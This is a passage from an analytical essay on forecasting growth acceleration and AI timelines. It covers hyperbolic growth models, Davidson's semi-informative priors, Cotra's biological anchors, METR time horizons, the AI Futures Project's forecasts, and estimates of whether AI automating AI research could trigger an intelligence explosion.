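Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a single curve. On that reading, growth was low and then rose once, so there is no trend to extend, and another rise would need a new cause. In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy but disagreed with the conclusion. The data after 1500 are better, and they show growth rising over several centuries rather than in one jump.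 A series of separate growth rates also needs more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it has to fit the data better to be equally believable.

Roodman, commenting on the same essay, objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. He granted that growth may come in episodes, and took seriously the possibility that no more will come. But he pointed out that episodes do not rule out a singularity. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every few days, the one after it could arrive within days.

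The period since about 1960 seems to me more informative than the ancient data. The growth rate would rise from 1500 to 1950 under either a gradual one-off change or a hyperbolic curve, but it would keep rising afterwards only under the hyperbolic curve. World growth has levelled off, which favours Garfinkel's reading of a one-off change, unless something is temporarily keeping growth below the hyperbolic curve.

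### The feedback that broke, and how AI might restore it

Economic growth probably stopped accelerating because of a change in population growth. In Kremer's mechanism, extra output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output again. In the twentieth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. The essay *1960* describes this as the cancellation of the singularity. Roodman cites United Nations projections in which population growth slows further, even in the high variant, where it falls to 0.7% a year by 2100.

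A second reason for doubt is that growth in rich countries has been steady. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be so steady. Robert Solow's standard growth model produces a constant rate because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate. Charles Jones proposed population growth as the underlying source, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth per person hardly changed. Roodman argues that without a good explanation, nobody can rule out that the steadiness is a pause lasting a century or two. This is a fair point, but people can reasonably expect a well-measured pattern to continue even if they don't know its cause.

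In Roodman's theoretical model, growth can still explode even if ideas are becoming harder to find. Judging by US data, each doubling of technology cuts the further technology gained per dollar of research to about an eighth. At that rate, an economy with constant output is still unstable in the model, and tends either to take off or to decay. Stability would be possible only if each doubling cut the gain to about one five-hundredth. However, the model assumes that higher output can increase every input, including the number of workers, and higher output no longer increases the number of workers.

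AI could restore the feedback loop between output, workers and ideas. If machines could do people's work, including research, firms could expand their workforce by building more machines. The additional machine researchers would produce more ideas, which would raise output and pay for more machines. The loop could also run faster than before, since a factory can build a computer in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a child. Roodman considers AI the most plausible channel for another growth explosion. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests that the steady growth of the past 200 years may be a "blip" that ends when technology restores the loop. The strength of the restored loop would depend on how well machines replace people, which is a question for growth models that include AI explicitly.

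This argument makes faster growth more plausible but weakens the case for a particular date. If growth speeds up only when machines can replace researchers, the timing depends on when someone builds those machines, and Bronze Age population figures don't help predict that. Growth could stay near 3% until then and rise steeply afterwards, regardless of the year in which the fitted curve reaches infinity.

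### Kurzweil's date from computing trends

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reaches 2045 by extending a trend in computing rather than economic output. Hanson cites Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for the prediction that a desktop computer would match a human brain's raw computing ability in roughly the mid-2020s. Hardware had by then been doubling every one to two years for decades. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil carried the trend forward, with the doubling time getting shorter. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing.

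Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of target as well as on the trend. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, a target of a million times instead of a billion would be reached ten years sooner. His method also needs programs that turn computing power into useful ability, and an economy that can turn that ability into output. Nordhaus's evidence on cheap computing and productivity shows that the last step is not automatic. The closeness of 2045 to Roodman's 2047 is weak support for either date, since Kurzweil was dating an amount of machine intelligence, while Roodman was dating the point at which an equation for output breaks down.

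### How long steady growth can last

Anyone who rejects all these curves still has to say what will happen to growth in the long run. Karnofsky argues that growth cannot continue at its present rate for more than about another 8,000 years. At 2% a year, output would multiply over that period by about 10^69, which is roughly the number of atoms in the Milky Way. It is hard to see how each atom could support an economy as large as today's, even if future goods are mostly information or experiences.

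Karnofsky uses this limit, along with Roodman's projection, to answer people who think that transformative AI this century is too strange to take seriously. He does not use the projection as his main forecast, and in *A note on historical economic growth* he calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. The limit does weaken the assumption that 3% growth is the natural state of an economy and that only departures from it need explaining. It barely helps with dates between 2040 and 2100, because 80 centuries is so long. An economy whose growth faded over the next thousand years would stay within the limit, as would one that exploded in the 2040s and then stopped.

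## Estimating when AI could do most human work

If growth speeds up only once machines can replace workers and researchers, a forecaster needs to know when someone will build such machines. People have estimated that date from how long AI researchers have been trying, how much computation a human-level system might need, and how fast current systems are improving. Their median dates run from 2027 to after 2100, largely because each method uses different evidence.

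### Years of trying without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns only how many researchers are at work, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what date this person should expect for AGI. He deliberately leaves out evidence such as chess programs and chatbots because he wants a starting estimate that can then be adjusted for other evidence.

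The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. Davidson rejects this version because in 1956 it would have put researchers' chance of success at 50% in their first year and more than 90% within ten years, and hardly any major technology has been that easy to develop.

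Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance of success. If that chance is 1/X, the yearly chance after n years of failure is 1/(n + X), and the total chance reaches about 50% after X years of trying. Davidson looked at comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and chose a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. If the first-year chance is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

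Counting calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although AI research involved far more people and computers in 2020. Davidson therefore also defined trials by growth in total research effort and by growth in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were rising quickly, so these definitions put many more trials before 2036 and raised his central estimates of the chance of AGI by then to 8% and 15%, respectively. His overall estimate gives 30% of the initial weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible.

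| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Karnofsky gives Davidson's central figure for 2060 as 13%. Davidson chose the weights by intuition and says that other people using the method would get different results. In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he adds that his 8% would fall to about 4% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2028, halfway through the 16-year period.

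Evidence about what AI can do could move the figure much further. Suppose recent progress is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Odds of 8 to 92 then become 80 to 92, a 47% chance. Anyone who quotes 20% by 2100 as a forecast today, rather than as a starting point, has to think that the abilities AI has gained since 1956 are almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

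### The computation a brain needs

Cotra's 2020 draft report used more specific evidence. It estimated how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that would become cheap enough for someone to try. Forecasters call the method "biological anchors" because it takes its reference points from biology.

Cotra began with a probability distribution for the computation such training would need. The computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood was near the low end, and the computation all animal brains performed during evolution was at the high end. Estimates based on how training computation grows with the size of a model fell in between. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, as chips got cheaper and budgets grew, and how much the amount needed would fall as algorithms improved.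 The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the chance that the affordable amount has passed the required amount.

Even a large error in estimating the brain's computation may move the forecast date by only a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the amount required every 2.5 years, and the largest budget doubles every two years. Together these trends double effective computation 1.3 times a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.6 years. The same error moves it by 4.2 years if budgets stop growing, and by 8.3 years if chips also stop getting cheaper. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how long the three trends last.

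Karnofsky summarises the results as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050 at the time, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In 2023 she gave a median of about 2036 for a narrower event, AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

The weak step is inferring ability from computation. A developer with enough computation may still lack the right training data or method, and a system might do most office work with far less computation than a brain uses. In 2020 forecasters had little other evidence, but they can now measure how much work AI systems complete.

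### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes. AI systems then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating a system's success rate to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than the professionals, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works.

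A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even when that length is near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the system again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

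METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates with a larger set of tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the recent models. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend.

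By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. When it added Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, so 16 hours is a safer starting point for a calculation.

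A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 2,000 | From 40 hours to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 7 months | 4 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 11 years |

Each doubling from 16 hours would have to take more than ten years for the horizon to reach 2,000 hours as late as 2100. METR has measured no doubling time close to that long. Forecasters who expect a late date must therefore doubt either that the horizon tracks real work or that the trend will last.

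The data so far are not enough to determine how long the exponential growth will last. METR reports that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Small changes in the data would also greatly change the estimated ceiling.

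### Success half the time

Most employers would want a worker who succeeds more than half the time. Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but 3.1 hours at 80%. The gap is about fivefold, or 2.4 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, the 80% horizon is less than a year behind the 50% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

Where mistakes have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is too low. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending Mythos Preview's success curve, assuming it is logistic in the logarithm of task length, gives a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes. That is nearly eight doublings below its 50% horizon, so reaching the same task length at 99% would take another 2.6 years if the horizon doubles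 every four months, or 4.6 years if it doubles every seven. This delay can explain why someone who requires high reliability forecasts 2033 instead of 2029, but it is far too short to explain a forecast of 2100.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a computer can check the answers. But most jobs involve other people, decisions that people only partly remember, and results that are hard to score. METR found that AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests checked it.

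The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and an experienced employee might finish the same task far sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's time horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter but grows equally fast, it is about ten doublings behind, which is 3.3 years if horizons double every four months and 5.8 years if they double every seven. A delay of decades would require slower growth, or abilities that are not improving exponentially.

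METR's November update included tests of judgement, which is one candidate for such an ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers get much of their progress in coding and mathematics from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for correct results. This method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as with choosing a research direction. Two tests on one date can't show whether judgement is improving slowly or just started from a lower level.

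Records of AI use inside companies are a more direct check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks and METR's trend were 41 and 33 times longer.

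Part of that gap probably reflects the difference between newcomers and insiders, which Naam says could be as much as tenfold. But if all of it reflects real weakness, the starting point is 16 minutes, and reaching 2,000 hours at 80% success, rather than 50%, takes about 13 doublings instead of seven. If each doubling takes four months, counting from November 2026, AI reaches that level in early 2031. At seven months per doubling it does so in 2034, and at two years in about 2052.

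Naam's claim about speed matters more than the gap itself. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continued, dates extrapolated from benchmarks would be of little use. But his record covers only four months at one company, and researchers may give models harder or vaguer work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Longer records from several companies would be the best evidence on this question.

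### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used METR's horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive. The group defines this as AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update used doubling times of 4 to 4.5 months and cut the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. That cut alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about half a year, from the forecast, but no one has measured which threshold is right.

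By August the group had become unhappy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help.

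For example, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Based on a METR study, he treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for current uplift. Starting there would require almost nine doublings and give a date in spring 2030. Employees at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4, which would make the date earlier, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

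The forecasts also had long tails. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave nearly a 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 80%. Forethought reports that earlier in the year, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave about a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. All the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government pause would make the dates later.

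On 10 November the group moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this is the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

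The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI that speeds up AI research. In the AI Futures model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%.

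The group checked its new date with several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One version of its full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic, which makes their agreement less impressive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The forecasters published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

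Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That seems a more reasonable response to one heavily redacted report. The report makes 2027 a serious possibility, but a model that assigned less than a 4% chance to a result that just occurred is a poor basis for confidence about the following twelve months.

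### Limits to computing power and the case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is well known for defending later dates. Forethought gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, and notes that his dates have moved earlier since 2023. In a 2025 essay, he argued that systems can beat experts at mathematics and programming problems but still be bad at carrying out a long plan or coping with ordinary confusion at work. He thinks that major new abilities have tended to arrive with enormous increases in computation, and that computation can't keep growing at its recent pace much beyond 2030. He also doubts that AI-designed software could make up for the shortfall in hardware.

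Money and construction time limit growth in computing power. A training budget that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so a budget of $1 billion would reach $1 trillion, roughly 1% of everything the world now produces. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. The AI Futures Project also accounts for these limits in its model. In a reply to a reader, it says it assumes slower growth in computing power and research staff further into the future, which spreads out the later dates.

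The slowdown's effect depends on how much progress is still needed when it starts. On METR's tasks, seven doublings at four months each would finish in early 2029, before a slowdown in 2030. Infobae reports that METR's researchers did not expect computing power, data or algorithms to slow progress much over the next 12 months. But they had changed their minds about this several times and have little confidence in the conclusion.

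Erdil's case is much stronger if the starting horizon for real work is about 16 minutes, as Naam has it. The table below assumes that horizons double at the stated rate from November 2026 until the start of 2030, and only every two years after that.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time before 2030 | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 4 months | 2029 |
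| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 7 months | 2033 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success) | 4 months | 2037 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success) | 7 months | 2045 |

The last date matches Erdil's median only by coincidence, since he did not calculate it this way. Still, a date in the 2040s needs no exotic assumptions. Someone who accepts that AI is improving exponentially can reach one by taking the company records at face value, using the older doubling time and expecting growth in computing power to slow around 2030. For the last row to move to 2100, each doubling after 2030 would have to take more than nine years, which would mean that progress had almost stopped.

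The best reply to Erdil is that AI is often just further behind on the same kind of curve in the abilities he thinks are missing, as METR's finding of similar trends in several fields suggests. AI that speeds up AI research could also partly replace additional hardware. The November judgement tests are the best evidence for Erdil's view, but if models start to produce evaluations that METR's staff would use, the case for waiting until the 2040s will be much weaker.

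All these dates are for work that people can do at a computer. METR's tasks involve no lifting, driving or nursing, and Erdil's 2045 estimate is explicitly for remote work. A forecast of when AI could do most human work, including physical jobs, also needs an estimate for robots, which neither time horizons nor programmers' uplift provides.

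## AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's 2027 dates depend heavily on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research produces better systems, and those systems do more of the research that follows. A forecaster may think that AI would take twenty years to match people at today's pace of research, but still predict that it will happen within a few years because she expects the pace to multiply.

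I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress can still fade if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

Most recent work on the loop considers only software and assumes a fixed number of computers. Developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and make. Chip factories and robots could add a slower loop.

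### The number that decides whether progress accelerates

Software efficiency is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. The key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If all the research so far took a million researcher-years and another million would make software four times as efficient, r is 2.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose the developer starts with one unit of past research and a workforce that does one unit a year. Successive doublings of the cumulative total then take one, two, four and eight more units. The table treats the workforce as constant within each step to keep the arithmetic simple.

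| r | Workforce at the start of each step | Years each step takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 16, 64 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

When r is 0.5, the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty, so progress gradually slows. When r is 1, workforce growth offsets the rising difficulty, and growth is exponential. When r is 2, each step takes half as long as the one before, and all the steps together fit into two years. The hyperbolic population curve reaches infinity at a finite date by the same arithmetic.

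In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that if hardware stopped improving on the day AI could do all AI research, better software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating. They estimate that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency between 1 and 4 times, a number they call r. Progress accelerates without better hardware if r is above 1.

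In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three subfields, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The table shows two of these and an earlier estimate for computer chess, all taken from a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

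| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The 90% range for the third subfield, reinforcement learning, is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model range is entirely above 1, and it is based on a rough measure. Ho and Whitfill note that papers on language leave out ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

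These estimates also come from years when computing power was growing very fast. Some of the gains credited to research may have needed the extra computing power, in which case r would be lower if only software improved. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly AI progress would speed up. The paper has more than twenty authors, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Averaged over the three subfields, the estimates imply that each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, the second 3.4 months and the third 2.6 months.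 After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

On that path, twenty years of progress at today's pace would take about three years, even if the pace levelled off at ten times today's. A forecaster can therefore think much work remains and still predict an early date. However, the calculation starts from full automation of AI research and assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else starts to limit progress.

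The 17-month estimate depends not only on r but also on how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. The averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by about 2.6. That is odd, because people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work, and Tadepalli assumes that doubling them at most doubles the rate. If r stays the same but doubling the researchers only doubles the rate, reaching ten times the pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. If doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, it takes nearly four years.

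Each cycle of AI improving AI also takes time. Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that efficiency can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation took three months and was ten times as efficient as the last, efficiency would rise 10,000-fold in a year but would never become infinite. Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. A 10,000-fold rise would still be explosive for practical purposes, so his result affects how to interpret the equations more than whether to worry about such growth.

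Software must also eventually run out of room for improvement. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden assumed that six to sixteen tenfold gains in efficiency remain after full automation. They count each gain as about a year of recent AI progress, so in their model an explosion would compress six to sixteen years of progress into a shorter period and then stop.

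### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power, and better software can't create more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments.

Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If computing stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, the return that matters for an explosion is a third of r. That reduces the estimates of r from 1.89 to 0.63 and from 1.26 to 0.42, and with either value, progress fades. Ho and Whitfill also measured research input directly, using OpenAI's growth in staff and computing since 2022, and got an r of about 0.96, which is slightly below 1 before any correction.

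Under that formula, extra researchers always help at least a little. If each advance strictly requires some amount of experimenting, progress can't grow faster than the supply of computing, whatever r is. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an intermediate case, using a common economic formula in which progress depends moderately strongly on computing. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That limit is low for an explosion but well above the tenfold rise in Chan and colleagues' calculation, so a large temporary burst is still possible before the rising difficulty of finding ideas slows it.

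Readers of the post replied that the ratio of researchers to computing has already varied by several orders of magnitude. If the formula were right, one of the two should have become a hard limit by now, and neither has. The post's author found this objection persuasive against the simple version of the formula, but less so if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models.

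I think the main question is how large the experiments need to be. Eth and Davidson reply to the computing objection that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing, so the same machines can run more of them. That works if researchers can learn what they need from tests of a fixed size. If a useful test has to be, say, a hundredth the size of the latest training run, better algorithms help much less, because they allow more ambitious training runs and the tests have to grow with them.

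There is little evidence on how readily labour can replace computing power in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimates depend on how the model is set up and, according to Tadepalli, range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues read the data as ruling out a software-only intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

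*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a team at the University of Chicago, supports the objection. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and confirm. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs, so a researcher limited to small experiments could easily have missed it. However, researchers already predict the results of large runs from small ones with some success, and a huge automated workforce might get much better at it.

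I would quote an r of 1.2 to 1.9 only alongside the correction for computing, which is also a guess but is large enough to reverse the conclusion.

### Research tasks that AI can't do

If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their current speed, research would go ten times faster. It could not go any faster until someone automated part of that tenth. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where AI now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

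In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli asks whether automation could spread quickly enough to keep ahead of this problem. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because efficiency alone leaves a growing number of AI researchers waiting for people to finish the human part, while capability alone spreads a fixed AI workforce over more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

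Tadepalli measured capability by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so 100 hours of that work would fall to about 40 after one doubling and 16 after two. Counting only the horizon growth that comes from software, the return on capability is 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

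| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. Most of the uncertainty comes from how quickly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

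The capability result is more robust than the wide interval suggests, at least to changes in how fast horizons double. In his baseline, they double every 131 days. With everything else unchanged, capability would become the obstacle only if the doubling time exceeded about 15 months. Naam's slower figures from OpenAI's own research are a reason to take even that possibility seriously.

The model leaves out experimental computing. Applying Ho and Whitfill's correction would cut the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.36, so Tadepalli's simulations describe the chances of an explosion if the computing objection is wrong. The model also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it is unsuitable for the fully automated laboratory in Chan and colleagues' calculation.

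### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside AI companies. The company's most direct measure is the share of its own research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining three quarters is slightly harder work or a different kind of work.

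The share of research work led by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If the AI-led 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 35% faster.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code its engineers merge per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. Discoveries may not have risen as much, since engineers who can produce code quickly will probably write code they would once have skipped. Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions with those of its Mythos Preview model, which made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This is at least some evidence that OpenAI values the models' work, since it could have used those machines for experiments.

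The strongest result is still METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. This does not prove that an intelligence explosion has started, because a laboratory that adopts a good tool can double its pace once and then speed up no further. The feedback loop sustains itself only if the pace keeps rising after staff and computing power stop growing, and both are still growing at Anthropic.

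### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to test that condition directly. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each extra point must add to research productivity for acceleration to continue without more people or computers. Their answer comes from multiplying three quantities:

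- the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they set at 1 because both roughly triple each year;
- the number of index points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is 6.5;
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra index point, which nobody has measured well.

The product must exceed 1, so the last quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

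Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to 9% a point when spread over that range. Gains of 15% a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

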